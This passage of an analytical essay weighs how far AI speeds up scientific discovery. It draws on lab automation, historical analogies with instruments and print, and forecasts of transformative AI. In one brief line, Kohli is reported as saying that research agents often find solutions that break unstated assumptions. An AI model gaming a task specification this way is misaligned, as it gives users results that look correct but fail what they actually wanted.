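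If this explanation is right, experimental science should speed up first where robots can run many cheap tests and a machine can score them. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a test of this idea in February 2026. They connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells, using machinery taken from them. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to choose the next batch.

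Over six rounds, the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The protein glows, so a machine could measure each mixture's yield, but people still had to prepare and load the ingredients. The work covered only one protein. Simpler software might also have found good mixtures with that many tests, so the language model may not account for all of the savings.

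The experiment suggests that AI can help in a laboratory when the goal can be measured by a single number and each test is quick. But the gain was much smaller than in mathematics, and GPT-5 improved a known process instead of finding a new biological mechanism. Robots also can't remove biological delays, such as the time mice take to age.

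## Whether AI opens new domains or speeds existing work

People who disagree about what AI will do for science often have different earlier tools in mind. Those who compare AI to the telescope expect a rush of new findings, while those who think of the printing press expect slower changes that are hard to measure. Others think AI mainly speeds up work within existing theories, and still others see it as a general method of invention. The record of earlier tools offers a way to test all four views.

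### A telescope for data

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, calls AI the latest in a line of instruments that includes the telescope and the microscope, and says it can scan "the vastness of the data-universe". Scientists now collect far more data than anyone can look at, so a discovery can go unnoticed in their own records.

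Kohli's best example comes from brain research. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google used AI to reconstruct the cells in a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The electron-microscope images filled more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and contained over 150 million synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A person who marked one synapse a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 1,250 years to finish. The reconstruction also revealed previously unknown structures. AI complemented the electron microscope here, much as the Cambridge computer complemented X-rays when Kendrew worked on myoglobin.

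A tool can open a domain without new data. Georgescu's *Science Needs Scientists* describes a 1953 computer simulation by Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou. They modelled a chain of masses joined by springs whose force was not quite proportional to how far they were stretched. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it spread out, came back and spread out again. Physicists already had the equations, but nobody had been able to work through them far enough to see this behaviour. The result helped start the study of chaos and of solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel.

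A model is less like a telescope when it makes predictions. Kohli estimates that GNoME's list of crystals delivered 800 years' worth of progress in a day, but chemists found little on it that was new, credible and useful. Kohli accepts that laboratories still have to make and test the materials.

Early microscopes also misled people by showing imaginary globules in animal tissue, but Lister could use the laws of optics to trace the blur and remove it. Scientists can rarely correct an AI system's errors this way. *AI in Science: When Measurement Instruments Learn* (Žliobaitė, 2025) points out that a traditional instrument applies a fixed rule that its makers can calibrate. An AI system learns its rule from data, so two systems with different training can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, and their users often can't see why.

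### Faster work inside existing theories

In the 2026 Asimov Press essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that AI predicts well within existing theories but is poorly suited to replacing them. Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions.

Djajadikerta's main example is the London cholera outbreak of 1849. The physician William Farr found that death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames and concluded that bad air collected in low places, but the low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. It could not have found the cause, because nobody had recorded anything about microbes in the water. More recently, a model trained on ten million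 simulated solar systems learned to predict orbits accurately without learning anything that corresponded to gravity.

Old data can support new theories. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made, although he first had to give up the assumption that planets move in circles. New observations also did not guarantee a new theory, since people had been looking at bacteria for two centuries before Koch proved that they could cause disease.

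Work within an existing theory can also be fast and valuable. Koch's contemporaries found most of their bacteria after germ theory was available, and crystallographers solved the structures of thousands of proteins without changing atomic theory. If Djajadikerta is right, AI could still speed up science a great deal, at least until little was left to discover within existing theories.

Djajadikerta expects AI scientists to favour ideas that fit established results, because they have no other way to judge quality. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can confirm a result that experts did not expect. AI could therefore refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but people had precisely stated it 27 years earlier. AI systems are weaker at finding questions for themselves. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI-generated ideas posed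 a research question absent from the papers the agents started with. Human researchers also mostly work on existing questions, so the 10.5% needs to be compared with the human rate.

How scientists use AI also seems to matter. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined more than a million papers. Those that applied an existing AI model did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways. Those that adapted a model to a problem in their own field did relatively better at introducing new terms that other scientists took up. These findings are only correlations, and the study needed ten years of citations for each paper, so it covers little work with language models.

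*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Gans that suggests the narrowing could be temporary. In the model, moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier and draws scientists towards it, while highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel research.

Georgescu worries instead that AI may discover things without anyone understanding them. On this view, scientists understand a theory only when they have the skill to use it. Poor understanding has slowed science before. Herschel's infrared light remained an oddity for decades, and Perutz needed 11 years after his first structure of haemoglobin to explain how the protein worked. But physicists have used quantum mechanics productively for a century while disagreeing about what it means, so incomplete understanding doesn't always stop progress.

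### A new kind of print

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. It argues that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A language model sums up more text than anyone could read, much as a market price sums up facts about supply and demand that no single buyer knows. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

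This comparison fits AI's effect on scientific papers well. BITNET helped researchers at less prestigious universities most, and language models seem to have raised output most among scientists who did not grow up writing English. Early readers of print had to learn which printers to trust, and journal editors now face a similar problem with polished AI-assisted papers. If AI is like print, its effect on discovery should depend heavily on institutions and be hard to measure.

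The comparison with printing fits mathematics much less well. A press in 1500 could distribute a list of unsolved problems but could not solve any of them, whereas AI disproved the Erdős conjecture. Someone who agrees with Farrell and colleagues could reply that AI was still drawing on what people knew, because it used known techniques in a new place, but human mathematicians usually work that way too. If "retrieval" includes finding a proof that nobody has written, calling AI retrieval doesn't show what it can't do.

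Farrell and colleagues allowed in March 2025 that future systems might differ from the models they described. Agents that run code, check their proofs and try again are already much less like a library catalogue than those models were.

### A method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggest in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019, first circulated in 2018) that AI based on neural networks may be an "invention of a method of invention", a phrase the economist Zvi Griliches used for hybrid corn. Breeders had found a way of crossing plants that let them develop many varieties, each suited to a different place, so the method was worth far more than any one variety.

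Cockburn and colleagues ask whether a technology changes how people invent, and whether it does so in many fields. Industrial robots do neither. Software for analysing brain scans changed neuroscience but has little use elsewhere. Neural networks could do both, which the economists say is true of only a handful of earlier inventions. One of these was the optical lens, which was used directly in spectacles but had a larger effect through telescopes and microscopes. The economists also found that by 2015 nearly two-thirds of AI papers were outside computer science, which shows that AI was spreading but not that it was producing discoveries.

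Lenses also show how unevenly a general method can help different fields. They led to the discovery of new moons within about 15 months of the first patent applications for a telescope, but took about 200 years to help prove the cause of a disease. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect AI's effects to be uneven too. Protein folding met the three conditions they cite from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a problem that suits AI: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to learn from.

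Their model also reveals a gap in the argument from Amdahl's law. In simplified form,

discoveries per scientist = questions × ideas × chance that a test succeeds × tests per scientist

AI can raise the chance that a test succeeds, so that a laboratory needs fewer tests even if each takes as long as before. About 19% of RFdiffusion's protein designs bound their targets, so a laboratory needs to test about five, on average, to find one that works. With a success rate a hundred times lower, it would need to test about 500. Counting only the hours that AI saves in design would miss most of this gain.

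Better predictions don't help much when an unavoidable experiment takes years, as a study of ageing does. Laboratories also need enough capacity to test good ideas. Using an earlier model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024) that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing.

Cockburn and colleagues share some of Georgescu's concern about understanding. They imagine an AI that cheaply finds DNA's double helix from X-ray data, but someone with broader knowledge of biology would probably still have to notice that the structure suggests how cells copy their genes.

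### Where the comparison with instruments fails

A language model by itself has only what people have already recorded, so unlike a telescope, it can't supply new observations. Connecting it to a laboratory removes much of this difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses the term "AI Scientist" only for systems that also carry out experiments, physically or by computer, and revise their hypotheses in response. When GPT-5 directed the robots at Ginkgo, it received measurements of mixtures that no one had tested. GPT-5 chose which observations to make, and the laboratory equipment made them, as a telescope would.

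In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that AI differs in kind from earlier instruments because it can propose, criticise and revise explanations. Their research agent, Denario, identified hidden symmetries that keep some alternative theories of gravity mathematically sound. But they gave it that task, and they expect people to keep deciding which questions matter.

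Kohli expects AI to help choose the questions too, but for now people still do most of the choosing. Scientists who work with agents currently have to describe each problem very precisely, Kohli reports, because otherwise the agents tend to find a solution that breaks an unstated assumption.

AI already contributes to its own improvement. Kohli reports that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, has made Google's computing more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly use general-purpose AI to speed up AI research. None of the six historical tools could contribute to its own improvement without people designing each improvement.

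### Sorting the results by r and S

The table sorts some of the main results from AI by whether they change r (the speed of the search), S (the reachable pool) or D (the discoveries already made).

| Result | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of long-open mathematical problems | Mainly raises r | People could in principle have found them |
| Better weather forecasts and cheaper protein production | Raises r | Both improve work that people already did |
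| Hundreds of millions of predicted protein structures | Raises S | Laboratories could not have surveyed so many |
| Reconstruction of brain tissue | Raises S | Tracing the cells by hand would take too long |
| Designed proteins | Raises both | Researchers already designed some, but AI makes many more practical |
| More papers per scientist | Unclear | Papers are not the same as discoveries |
| Narrower range of topics | Neither | Scientists search a different part of the same pool |
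| Loss of support for results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lowers D | Questions that seemed nearly settled are open again |

Mathematics is the hardest case to classify. People soon posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that humans could have found the original proof, although simplifying a proof is easier than finding one. If mathematicians would have needed centuries to find it, the difference between raising r and raising S matters little in practice.

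The model also assumes that D can only rise, but the refutation reopened questions and led to new results. A discovery can therefore make a mature field more like a new one.

How long a burst can last depends on whether AI mostly raises r or S. In the mature field from the earlier example, ten discoveries remain and researchers find 5% of them a year. Suppose AI raises that share tenfold, to 50%. Researchers would then make 5 discoveries in the first year instead of 0.5, but only about 0.3 in the fifth year, compared with 0.4 without AI. A tenfold acceleration can therefore last for decades only if S keeps growing.

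### Forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasts of it assume that AI will greatly speed up science. The history of scientific tools is good evidence that tools can do this, but it gives less support to the boldest forecasts.

Amodei's prediction amounts to roughly a tenfold acceleration across all of biology, and none of the historical cases shows a rise that large across a whole science. The discovery of new protein folds sped up five- or sixfold over about 15 years. Between 1882 and 1889, researchers grew ten of the main disease-causing bacteria and linked them to diseases, but they had already seen four of the ten before 1882, so that count overstates how much discovery sped up. Each burst involved only one kind of finding, and both faded. Kohli makes an even bolder forecast of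 dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs within five years, a period in which only 15 prizes are awarded in physics, chemistry and medicine.

A general method could do better than any earlier tool if it caused bursts in many fields at once. Suppose a science has ten equally productive fields and AI eventually speeds up each of them tenfold for a few years. If only one field is in its burst at a time, the total rate is

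(10 + 9) / 10 = 1.9 times the old rate

If all the bursts coincide, the rate is 10 times the old one. The historical cases suggest the bursts will be staggered, because complements arrived at very different times in different fields. But AI can supply some of its own complements, such as software and data analysis, so its bursts may overlap more than earlier ones did.

Economists' forecasts also depend on bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years. That estimate leaves out changes to science, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to be large so soon. The mathematics of 2026 shows that one science can change greatly in much less than ten years, although the effect on GDP will probably take longer.

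They also describe work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose model allows for automation that improves further automation. Even so, output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40, because the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In a related calculation, Jones supposes that AI does all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, infinitely fast. As in Amdahl's law, the economy then grows to

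1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times its original size

This limit applies only if the other two-thirds of the economy stays as slow as before. Discoveries that led to much better robots, for example, would raise the limit.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's skill at tasks that are easy to check will carry over to tasks that aren't. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay by cpwalker, reports that Amodei is 90% confident that AI will have the research ability of Nobel laureates within ten years, and that about half of his remaining doubt is about whether this skill will carry over. The essay gives the example of Kosmos, a 2025 research agent whose statements were 85% accurate when it analysed data but only 58% accurate when it interpreted the combined results.

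Such figures can go out of date quickly. In early 2026, the same essay put AI's success rate on open mathematical problems at 1% to 2%. By October, OpenAI's model had solved or made progress on about 9% of a different set of problems.

### Whether AI research is ready for a burst

AI research could matter more to these forecasts than any other field because its discoveries can improve the tool that researchers in every other field use. The case for a rapid burst is that AI researchers already have most of the complements they need. Agrawal and colleagues point out that they can test a design by running code, without waiting for crystals to grow or mice to age, which allows thousands of experiments a day. They also build the tools they use, as did many of the physicists who made major discoveries in astronomy.

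Good judgement about which ideas to pursue is one complement that still seems to be missing. AI agents can already do the engineering, but they performed poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Agrawal and colleagues also mention shortages of computing power and energy. AI can make better use of the available chips, but it can't quickly build new factories or power stations.

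Computer chips are a useful precedent because engineers have long used computers to design better ones. This feedback helped sustain progress for decades, but it did not make it explode, and each doubling still came to need many more researchers. AI could break this pattern if it replaced researchers as well as helping them.

AI research may also be using up its ideas faster. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in regular use as an idea and counted how many were active at a time. The ceiling on that number rose after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and again after the 2017 introduction of the design behind modern language models. Each time, the number of active ideas later fell below the new ceiling, and the second fall was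 steeper. The researchers found a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold.

This resembles saturation, but nouns are only a rough proxy for ideas, and researchers may have settled on a common vocabulary. AI also became far more capable during the years when the field was supposedly running out of new ideas, so the measure may miss what matters most for performance. Lu and colleagues say the data since 2022 are too limited for a firm conclusion about language models.

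Even if each AI method reaches its limit, the field could keep accelerating as long as new methods arrive in time. Particle accelerators improved this way for 60 years, with new designs replacing old ones that had reached their limits. Progress slowed when the next machine became too expensive, and the cost of chips and electricity could slow AI in the same way.
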